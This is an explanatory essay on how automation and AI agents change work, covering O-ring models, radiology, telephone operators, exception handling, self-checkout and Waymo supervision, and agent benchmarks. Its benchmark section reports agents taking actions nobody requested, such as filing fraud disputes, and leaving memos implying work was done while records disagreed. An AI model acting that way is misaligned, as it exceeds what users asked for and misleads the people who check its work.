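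Workers can miss out in more ordinary ways too. Autor gives the example of a builder who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator, and whose wages will generally fall as excavators spread. Newcomers can also compete away any gains. When American house prices rose, so many people became estate agents that the occupation's average earnings did not rise.

### More time for fewer tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's limited time to Kremer's model. A worker has *h* hours to spread over *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is a constant *a* times the hours spent on it. With the hours spread evenly, output is (*ah*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If machines take over *k* of the tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker has all *h* hours for the other *n* − *k*, and output becomes

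θ<sup>*k*</sup> × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

This is higher than before whenever

θ > (*ah*/*n*) × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)<sup>(*n*−*k*)/*k*</sup>

Here *ah*/*n* is the quality the worker used to achieve, and the factor after it is less than 1. So the machine can do a task worse than the worker did and still raise output, because the worker has more time for the other tasks. The thresholds for a job of ten tasks are as follows.

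| Tasks automated | Worker's time for each remaining task | Lowest machine quality that raises output, as a share of the worker's old quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times as long | 39% |
| 5 | 2 times as long | 50% |
| 9 | 10 times as long | 77% |

These thresholds make automation look more worthwhile than it is, because the model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. It implies that machines exactly as good as the worker at six of the ten tasks would multiply output 39 times. But spending ten times as long on a contract does not make it ten times as good. The gain from extra time is plausible when people are rushed, and it should shrink as they get enough time.

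Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once rather than one at a time. With the same ten tasks and output worth $100 a day, suppose each tool does one task 60 per cent as well as the worker did and rents for $57 a day. One tool adds $55 a day, which is less than its rent. Two add $115, just covering their combined rent of $114, and adding a third would lose money. The firm therefore goes straight from no tools to two.

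Whether the firm then employs more or fewer people depends on the elasticity of demand, as it did for cloth, and on how many tasks are left. A post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if that is the last task, but still has to employ someone if nineteen others remain. On this reasoning, truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, are at more risk of being replaced than management consultants, although AI can already help with far more of a consultant's work. A reader replied that people in jobs with many linked tasks should then expect their value to keep rising and then fall suddenly.

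Firms may also automate tasks that people do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a sequence of steps and show that a firm may do best to give AI an unbroken run of them, including some at which people have the advantage. Suppose software reads an insurance claim, looks up the policy, compares the photographs with the description and drafts a reply. A clerk might be slightly better at judging the photographs, but stopping the process to brief the clerk could cost more than the better judgement is worth. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

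### Who else could do the remaining work

The O-ring argument concerns what the remaining work is worth to an employer. Pay also depends on how many other people could do that work. Autor and Thompson use this to explain why accounting clerks' pay rose while inventory clerks' pay fell. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they describe the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measure the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent and employment tended to fall. Because the measure relies on written job descriptions, a change in how officials describe a job can look like a change in the job itself.

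The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Writing simple code distracts a senior engineer but is most of what a junior engineer has to offer, so a tool that writes it may raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior's. Automation can also lower the skill an occupation requires at one time and raise it at another. Software and handheld scanners took over pricing and record-keeping in warehouses, and Amazon hired large numbers of people to do the remaining work. The company is now trying to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots, and the jobs that remain may be fewer, more technical and better paid.

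Autor and Thompson do not expect every partnership between people and machines to last. In chess and Go, a person and a computer together briefly played better than either could alone, but the programs then improved until the person added nothing.

### Radiologists ten years after the forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, machines would interpret medical scans better than they did.

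A decade after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, hospitals cannot find enough of them. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a shortage that continues while the number of scans keeps growing. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, says demand for radiologists rose 26 per cent over the decade, a figure best taken as rough, and that nearly all of them use AI every day. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton now admits his predictions about jobs were wrong.

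*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technicians. Technicians position patients and run the scanners, and software that interprets images does not reduce that work. Their shortage is therefore not evidence that radiologists' own tasks are hard to automate, although some people cite it as such.

AI may explain only part of the growth in demand for radiologists. If Dans's 26 per cent measures hours of work, and AI saved no time, then hospitals needed 26 per cent more scans to produce that growth. If AI cut the time per scan by a tenth, they needed 40 per cent more (1.26/0.9). The more time AI saved, the more the number of scans must have risen. Cheaper cloth led people to buy more of it, but few patients have a scan because reading it has become cheaper. Quicker readings may have led doctors to order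 somewhat more scans, but an ageing population and new uses for scanning would have raised the number without AI.

It is also unclear whether AI has made radiologists much better at their remaining work, as the focus argument requires. AI systems can now spot abnormalities, measure tumours, put urgent scans first and draft a preliminary interpretation, according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026). But Li and colleagues cite a large experiment in which seeing an AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate only when they could combine the predictions with what they knew about the patient. Related work found that people give too little weight to a model's output and make less effort when the model looks confident.

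Rules in the United States also generally require a licensed physician to interpret the scan and sign the report, even if software has examined it first. This keeps human time per scan from falling very far, so radiologists' hours rise and fall with the number of scans. It also makes radiology a weak test of the O-ring model, because hospitals would still need radiologists even if a machine read every scan perfectly. The growth in scans probably explains most of the demand for radiologists, and the rules probably explain why AI has not yet offset it. No figure here shows that AI itself has created work for them.

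If the rules were relaxed, the two theories could lead to opposite predictions for radiologists. A radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans has more time for difficult diagnoses and for advising other doctors, which should raise the value of that work. But interpreting scans is the expert part of the job, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' pay to fall if AI takes over diagnosis and nurses can then do more of the remaining work. Much would also depend on how hospitals reorganize the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a hospital that could have one person handle consultations and monitor the AI, or could split these tasks between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. Today's radiologists might be well suited to only one of those two roles.

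Wu also argues for continuing to teach people to read scans, because a doctor who cannot do a task cannot tell when the machine gets it wrong.

### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls in the United States, and the job was among the most common for young women. Operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the company that ran most of the network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the technology to replace operators dated from the 1880s, but AT&T began to install it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish.

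Feigenbaum and Gross explain that nearly everything else AT&T did depended on how operators handled calls, so the company had to reorganise and adapt the equipment before it could begin automating. Even then, they found, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. Li and colleagues calculate the same advantage of scale for AI. Much as one would expect from the O-ring model, links between tasks protected the operators, but only until AT&T had reorganised around automatic switching.

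Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the American telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that made the change at different times to measure what happened to the women who worked as operators. Most of the operating jobs disappeared, though some work remained, such as long-distance calls and enquiries. Unlike a scan, which still takes a radiologist's time, a directly dialled local call took no operator time, so growth in the number of local calls could not make up for the lost jobs.

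Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because clerical and service work grew, including some new kinds. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that women who were already operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

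## Handling exceptions and supervising the machines

Few machines replace human work as completely as direct dialling did for local telephone calls. Usually some work is left for people, and it can take longer than the old job did.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an office now uses software to read each supplier's invoice, match it to an order and send the money. When something goes wrong, somebody has to notice. That is easy if the software stops and hands the invoice to a clerk (an escalation). If the software pays the wrong amount and carries on, the office may not find out until the supplier complains weeks later.

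A clerk who takes over an invoice half-way has to work out its history from emails and whatever the software recorded. Someone who had handled it from the start would already know that half the goods went back, or that the supplier changed banks in March. If the software has already acted wrongly, the clerk also has to get money back, correct the accounts and perhaps apologise.

Some of the work continues even when nothing fails. Staff check payments that look fine, since otherwise they would find only the mistakes that the software or a supplier reported. They also maintain the system, for example when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices or the company changes its spending limits.

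Together these make up the residual time:

residual time = escalated cases × time each + completed cases × checking time + missed errors × repair time + upkeep

Completed cases are those the machine finishes without escalating. Missed errors are completed cases that turn out to be wrong after the office has let them through.

Suppose the office spends 6 minutes on each of 1,000 invoices a week, or 100 hours in total. The software completes 80 per cent of them and escalates the other 200 to a clerk, who spends 15 minutes on each. Checking a completed invoice takes 1 minute, and 3 per cent of the completed invoices need 45 minutes of repair. The second column of hours assumes 20 minutes for each escalation and 2 minutes for each check, with the other figures unchanged.

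| | Hours a week | Hours a week with slower escalations and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 escalated invoices | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Checks on 800 completed invoices | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 24 repairs | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Total before upkeep | 81.3 | 111.3 |

Software that completes four out of five invoices reduces hours by 19 per cent in the first column and increases them by 11 per cent in the second. The saving in the first column disappears if escalations take more than 20.6 minutes, checks take more than 2.4 minutes, or about 6 per cent of completed invoices need repair instead of 3 per cent.

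Reducing errors through more checking also takes a lot of time. Spending a second minute checking each completed invoice adds 13.3 hours, so it saves time only if it prevents at least 18 of the 24 repairs. The office might still want the extra check because the formula leaves out harm. For example, a payment to a fraudster that nobody discovers adds nothing to residual time.

### Why the leftover cases take longer

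The leap from 6 minutes an invoice to 15 needs explaining, and part of it has nothing to do with the handover. Machines tend to finish the cases that were quick anyway. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, works this out for the reviews a large company carries out before it buys or builds software, such as security and contract checks. Let *q* be the share of cases the machine escalates, *T* the time a case used to take, *h*<sub>0</sub> the average of *T*, and *e*(*T*) the chance that the machine escalates a case of that length. The share of the old labour that sits in the escalated cases is

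φ = *q* + Cov(*T*, *e*(*T*)) / *h*<sub>0</sub>

If long cases are more likely to reach a person, the covariance is positive and φ exceeds *q*. In the invoice office, suppose the 200 escalated invoices had always taken 12 minutes each and the other 800 had averaged 4.5 minutes. The software then completes 80 per cent of the invoices but only 60 per cent of the work. Recovering the context adds 3 minutes to each escalated invoice, bringing it to 15 minutes.

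A company that has recorded how long each case took can estimate φ before it buys anything. It runs the machine's escalation rule over old cases and adds up the hours spent on the ones the rule escalates. It can learn how much longer the hard cases take after a handover only by deploying the machine.

Canale uses an invented company with the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers to show how much staffing depends on the work left to people. The machine escalates about 23 per cent of cases, which accounted for 47 per cent of the labour before automation. If people can handle the escalated cases in half the old time and barely need to check the rest, the company needs 44 reviewers. If the escalated cases take 50 per cent longer than before, and checking, rework and upkeep all increase, it needs 169. The machine completes the same share of cases in both scenarios. Canale favours automating these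 reviews and hopes for an 80 per cent cut in labour, but neither these scenarios nor two intermediate ones produce a cut that large.

Upkeep matters most where volume is low. In another of Canale's examples, two kinds of review use the same software, and each kind needs 66 hours of support a month. The common kind, with 95 reviews a month, takes 36 per cent of its old hours, while the rare kind, with five, takes 45 per cent more than before, because each review requires 13 hours of support. In the invoice office, an employee who spent half of every week maintaining the software would cancel the entire saving. At 10,000 invoices a week, the same maintenance would add less than two hours of work per thousand invoices.

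An office can also cut its escalations by letting the software guess more often. Suppose the software completes 50 of the 200 hard invoices, which saves 12.5 hours of clerks' time and adds 50 minutes of checking. If it gets half of them wrong, the 25 repairs take nearly 19 hours and the office loses about 7 hours overall. The change saves time only if the software gets at least 35 of the 50 right. Reducing escalations this way can increase missed errors, so a drop in escalations is an improvement only if errors haven't risen to match.

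### Skills that fade without practice

The formula treats the time each escalation takes as fixed, but it may grow as people get out of practice at the work. Canale credits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge with the general point that automation leaves people the difficult jobs of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial control rooms, she argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

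Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An operator who has only monitored a plant for years may be a beginner at running it. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has occurred, so they require more skill than an ordinary shift. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

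Watching a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies that found even a motivated person can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. In the invoice office, if each check takes a minute, one of the 24 missed errors reaches the checker about every 33 minutes, too rarely to keep most people alert.

She concluded that the most reliable machines may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also concluded that the first generation of operators relies on skills learned before the machine arrived, which later recruits will not have had the chance to learn.

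Clerks who deal with 200 hard invoices a week get plenty of practice at them, so they are much better off than an operator who intervenes once a year. New clerks are more likely to have trouble, because beginners used to learn what a normal invoice looks like by processing the 800 easy ones, which nobody does by hand any more.

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without AI.

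A fall of 6 points in three months is large, and these doctors had done the examination by hand for years. But the comparison was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so hurry may explain some of the drop, and the patients may have differed. The result is decent evidence that something went wrong when doctors worked without the tool, but weaker evidence that they had lost a skill, since they may instead have got used to waiting for the tool's highlight.

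If lost practice raised the time for an escalated invoice from 15 minutes to 20, the office's saving would shrink from 19 per cent to 2. As one remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. Clerks who did 5 per cent of the easy invoices themselves would spend about three hours a week on them, much less than the time the slower escalations would add.

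### One person, several machines

Some exceptions happen in person instead of arriving in a queue on a screen. At a self-checkout, the customer waits at the till for help from an employee who typically looks after several tills at once. The number of machines or agents one person oversees at a time is called the supervision ratio. In standard queueing models, each extra machine adds more to the wait than the last.

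Suppose each till runs for nine minutes on average before it needs help, each problem takes a minute on average to solve, and both times vary at random.

| Tills per supervisor | Share of time spent solving problems | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |

Doubling the tills from five to ten makes customers wait four times as long. It also cuts the time the supervisor has left for watching from about half the shift to a sixth.

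For ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), the criminologist Adrian Beck surveyed 6,170 self-checkout supervisors in the United States, Britain, mainland Europe and Australia. Of these, 59 per cent usually worked alone. Among that group, 38 per cent watched seven or more machines, and 16 per cent watched nine or more. When asked whether they could monitor all their machines, 25 per cent of supervisors said no and another 38 per cent said only when it was quiet.

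The respondents came from nine large retailers that agreed to take part, and about half worked for a single retailer, so the figures do not represent the industry. The differences between supervisors are more useful. Of those with one to four machines, 47 per cent felt able to cope, compared with 26 per cent of those with nine or more. Even in the group with the fewest machines, more than half felt they could not always manage.

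A supervisor's workload evidently depends on more than the number of machines. More than half of supervisors dealt with age checks many times an hour, and the same was true of security tags and weight alerts. ECR Retail Loss points out that a shop with no age checks or weighing scales will produce far fewer alerts from the same number of tills, and that sales come in peaks. Over half the supervisors also reported barcodes that would not scan, trouble looking up loose items and payment problems at least hourly. Better design could remove many of these problems, which would help the supervisor as much as removing a till.

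Self-checkout supervisors have to solve problems and watch for unscanned goods at the same time, and they tend to put problem-solving first. When asked which part of the role mattered most, 55 per cent of those surveyed chose helping the shopper, 27 per cent responding to alerts and 18 per cent preventing abuse. One supervisor described worrying during every conversation that other customers were slipping things into their bags. Some of the losses that shops attribute to self-checkout may therefore result from staffing decisions, though the survey cannot show how much.

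Training had also shrunk. In an earlier survey, in 2011, two-thirds of supervisors had received at least a day of training. By 2022, only 28 per cent of those with any training had received a day or more, and about a third had received an hour or so. Of the trained supervisors, 42 per cent felt able to cope, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because people whom managers sent to the tills only at busy times were less likely to have been trained and saw the job at its worst.

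### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi fleets have many more vehicles per supervisor. Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Its paper *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person to 43 cars. That ratio includes cars that are charging or parked and need no help, so the number of active cars per person is lower. By June the fleet had grown to 3,500, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), so Waymo would have needed about 82 people on duty to keep the same ratio.

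Waymo's ratio of cars to remote operators is high for the industry. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress, and the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025.

Comparing Waymo's remote staff to shop till supervisors is misleading, because a till supervisor has to notice trouble and Waymo's staff don't watch the cars. The staff answer questions that a car sends when its software is unsure, and the software can accept or reject the answer. A small specialist team also deals with collisions and the emergency services.

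Staffing seventy posts round the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people on 40-hour contracts. Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week at the time, so remote staff spent at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, including any time they sat waiting. A driver would have needed perhaps half an hour for the same ride of about ten miles.

Human Progress concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own and are not "remote-controlled". Measured by staff time, this is right, because if every car were on the road, the staff could give each one 84 seconds of attention an hour. But 84 seconds is enough for eight ten-second questions, so the ratio of staff to cars is a poor guide to how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that his staff asked seven American companies, including Waymo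 and Tesla, how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer. The number of escalated cases, which is the first number needed to calculate the residual time, is therefore missing for the whole industry.

Remote assistance is only one of the taxi driver's tasks that people still do. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who cleans up what passengers leave behind, including human faeces and worse. Taxi drivers do this cleaning between fares, and it goes unrecorded, but at Waymo it is a separate job that belongs under upkeep.

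A remote worker can answer an automated car's question quickly and still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the American transport accident investigator, describes an example from a January morning in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and its software sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

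In this case the car behaved correctly until a person intervened. The employee had seconds to judge remotely a scene that had been developing before the question arrived, and four other cars had just treated the road as clear. The investigators have not determined the cause. Senator Edward J. Markey's office raises the possibility that the employee saw out-of-date pictures. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car set off, so delay seems unlikely to be the cause unless the connection was much worse than usual. The senator's stronger point is that every company had given assurances that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet this car followed it.

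### When every car needs help at once

Large teams have an advantage over the lone supervisor at the tills. With 3,000 cars and 70 people, chance differences between cars mostly cancel out, and somebody is nearly always free. This works only if the cars run into trouble independently.

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the jams. Waymo then suspended the service.

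This can happen abruptly. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need help from staff once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. That is 500 minutes of work an hour, which 12 people can handle with time to spare. Then a power cut makes each car need help after every ten minutes of driving. Twelve people can answer at most 720 requests an hour, so each car gets help only once every 83 minutes and spends more than 70 of those minutes standing still. To avoid a queue altogether, the company would need about 90 people, but only for that afternoon.

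Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may then answer the questions in an order that frees none of the cars.

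Waymo responded mainly by sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The company described the confirmation requests as an early precaution that it was now adjusting to a larger fleet. This is the same choice as letting the invoice software guess more often. It is probably right for a dead traffic light, for which the cars already have a rule, but it removes a human check when the streets are least orderly.

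### Failures without a call for help

Remote staff who only respond to a car's requests for help cannot correct a mistake the car has not detected. One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company's recall notice said the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes put avoiding other hazards first. The car would have had no reason to request help in either case.

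Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May, changed its software and procedures, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that no car hit anything.

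Waymo's record is otherwise very good. By its own count, over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. The regulator did not dispute that figure, but acted because one kind of failure had come back after Waymo said it had fixed it, on roads where a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people. An average over that many miles can completely hide a rare failure like this. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so old miles are an uncertain guide to the current version.

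Similarly, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct how they behaved around school buses, a month before the incident in Austin. Such repairs are part of upkeep, and a company has to pay for another each time one fails.

The November suspension applied only to freeways. Waymo kept its driverless service on city streets, where it was still giving more than half a million rides a week, and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This raised freeway staffing from one person for every 43 cars to at least one person in every car.

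## How reliably AI agents complete whole jobs

Waymo can judge its cars on more than 270 million miles of driving, but a company that gives office work to an AI agent has much less evidence. An AI agent does more than answer questions. It uses tools and takes actions to carry out a task of several steps. To give a refund, for example, it might find the order, read the returns policy, send the money and update the customer's record. The company needs to know how often the agent gets all four steps right, but it usually sees a success rate for single steps or short tasks, which is nearly always higher.

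### How small errors add up

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure at one step makes failure at the others no more or less likely, the whole job succeeds with probability

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

This is the O-ring formula with every step equally good.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
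| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that gets 95 steps in 100 right finishes a twenty-step job about a third of the time. Getting 99 in 100 right more than doubles that rate, although accuracy on single steps rises by only four percentage points.

Canale measured how often AI agents correctly complete single reviews and whole projects, using the kind of company reviews he hopes to automate. His benchmark, DGF-Bench, released in a September 2026 preprint, consists of 300 fictional projects written by a computer program. Each project goes through five or six reviews, such as purchasing, legal and security. In each review, the agent reads the file, chooses one of five decisions from approval to refusal, lists the problems and the actions they require, and quotes its evidence. A review passes only if every part is right,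 and a project passes only if all its reviews pass.

| Model | Single reviews passed | Whole projects expected if errors were independent | Whole projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 75% | 76.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 36% | 42.33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 19% | 24.67% |

The third column shows each model's rate multiplied by itself five or six times, depending on the project (about 5.7 on average). All three models did somewhat better than these estimates, presumably because their mistakes tended to fall in the same projects, and two mistakes in one project spoil only that project. Canale rightly warns against multiplying average rates without knowing how errors depend on one another, but here the estimates are close, though somewhat low.

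Much of the gap comes from strict marking. Gemini reached the correct decision in every review, and all 85 of its failures concerned the evidence. In one, it quoted two correct values from a record in reverse order. When Canale accepted quotations that differed only in order or number format, Gemini's success rate rose to 99.06 per cent of reviews and 94.98 per cent of projects. If errors were independent, the review rate would again predict success on about 95 per cent of projects, so errors still compound, but from a much higher success rate per review.

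DGF-Bench also shows how companies can give an agent fewer chances to make mistakes by handing some steps to ordinary software. Canale had supplied the rules as computer code and the facts as structured data, and an ordinary program that applied the rules passed all 1,700 reviews. But somebody has to put the rules and facts into that form first, and DGF-Bench doesn't measure that work. It also doesn't measure human reviewers, whose errors compound too.

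### Running the same task again

Two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time can differ greatly in value. Suppose one always completes the same 60 tasks in every hundred and fails the remaining 40, while the second has a 60 per cent chance of completing each task. A company can find out which 40 tasks the first agent fails and give them to staff. Any of the second agent's results may be wrong, so someone has to check them all.

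Only repeated runs can show whether an agent completes a task reliably or just occasionally. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. When Canale ran 15 of his projects three times, Gemini passed nine on every run, passed five on some runs and failed one on every run. GPT-5.6 Luna passed three on every run, passed six on some runs and failed six on every run.

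The best-known tests that repeat each task come from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations first released in 2024. In each task, an AI plays a customer with a history and a goal, such as getting an earlier flight, and the agent has a database and tools for changing bookings or orders. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of the retail tasks in a single attempt and on 25 per cent in all eight attempts. If it had had an independent 61 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task, the second figure would have been 2 per cent. So it could do a good share of the tasks reliably but was inconsistent on many others.

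Agents now pass more than 80 per cent of the original tasks, so the benchmark's makers added a harder set about banking, described in *τ-knowledge* by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent has to search 698 documents on products and internal procedures while it talks to the customer. A typical task draws on about 19 documents and takes between nine and ten actions. In one task, the customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit, and the agent has to notice that the two policies interact and that the order matters.

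In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5 per cent of the banking tasks in a single attempt and 9.3 per cent in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4 and 20.6 per cent. The 16.8-point gap between GPT-5.5's two figures comes from tasks it solved on some attempts but not all. Each of these succeeds at most three times in four, so they must make up at least 22 per cent of the tasks. They are awkward for a bank because a trial run could easily suggest that the agent can handle them.

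The newest scores are higher again. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3 per cent and Grok 4.6 second with 50.7, so the best agents still fail about half of the tasks. The firm ran its own tests, so part of the rise since GPT-5.5 may come from a different set-up.

Sierra found that the weaker agents searched once at the start and relied on those results, while the stronger ones searched again when the customer mentioned something new. Many models also took the right actions but added others nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. A customer might not discover the extra action for weeks.

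AI agents that talk on the telephone are catching up with text agents. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score for voice agents on the older tasks rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, compared with about 85 per cent for text agents.

Repeated runs also help show whether a ranking is reliable. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, the top two models were five tasks apart out of 555, so the researchers ran everything twice more to see whether the order would hold.

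### Paid work from start to finish

Freelance projects take longer than the tasks in customer-service tests, and success depends on a client liking the result rather than on a definite right answer. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

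At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

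The best agent's success rate rose sixfold in nine months, but Fable 5 still failed five projects out of six. Even an agent that fails this often can save human time. Suppose a company lets the agent try every project first, has somebody check the result, and gives the failures to a freelancer who starts from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and a person would need *T* hours, this saves human time whenever the check takes less than *p* × *T* hours. For the average project, which takes a person 28.9 hours, the check could take up to 43 minutes with the best agent of October 2025 and more than four and a half hours with Fable 5. The agent's success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer, so the saving would be greatest on long projects.

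The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on computing per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, 50% more than the average freelancer's price.

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where long projects go wrong. The researchers worked with 13 professionals to turn real material into 11 projects, such as an audit, a refinancing and a set of legal contracts, and divided these into 150 subtasks. New documents and client comments arrive during each project, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them. The researchers scored each subtask as it came in and then the final package, both out of 100.

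The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65.0 on the final packages and scored at least 90 on half of the subtasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 63.7 on the packages and took two hours per project, compared with ten and a half for Opus 5. All seven agents scored 11 to 19 points lower on final packages than on subtasks. In a financial due diligence project, Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the subtasks and 54.6 on the package.

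That drop is a different problem from compounding, because a package has requirements that no single subtask has, above all that its files agree with one another. One agent learned that a payment was 42.492 million yuan instead of 48.415 million. It recorded the correction in a note but left the old figure in the table used for the calculations. In another project, a closing memo recorded that some data had arrived, but the task list still gave the missing data as the reason for delay. Someone who checked only the note or the memo would have thought the work was done.

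An early mistake can also spoil the steps that depend on it. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless job, which a single mistake already rules out, but it makes the repair longer. But agents can repair their own mistakes, which a calculation that treats every early failure as final would miss. In a forensic accounting project, Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook, noticed the gap during the next subtask and rebuilt the file of 3,327 transactions. It then got the highest score on that project.

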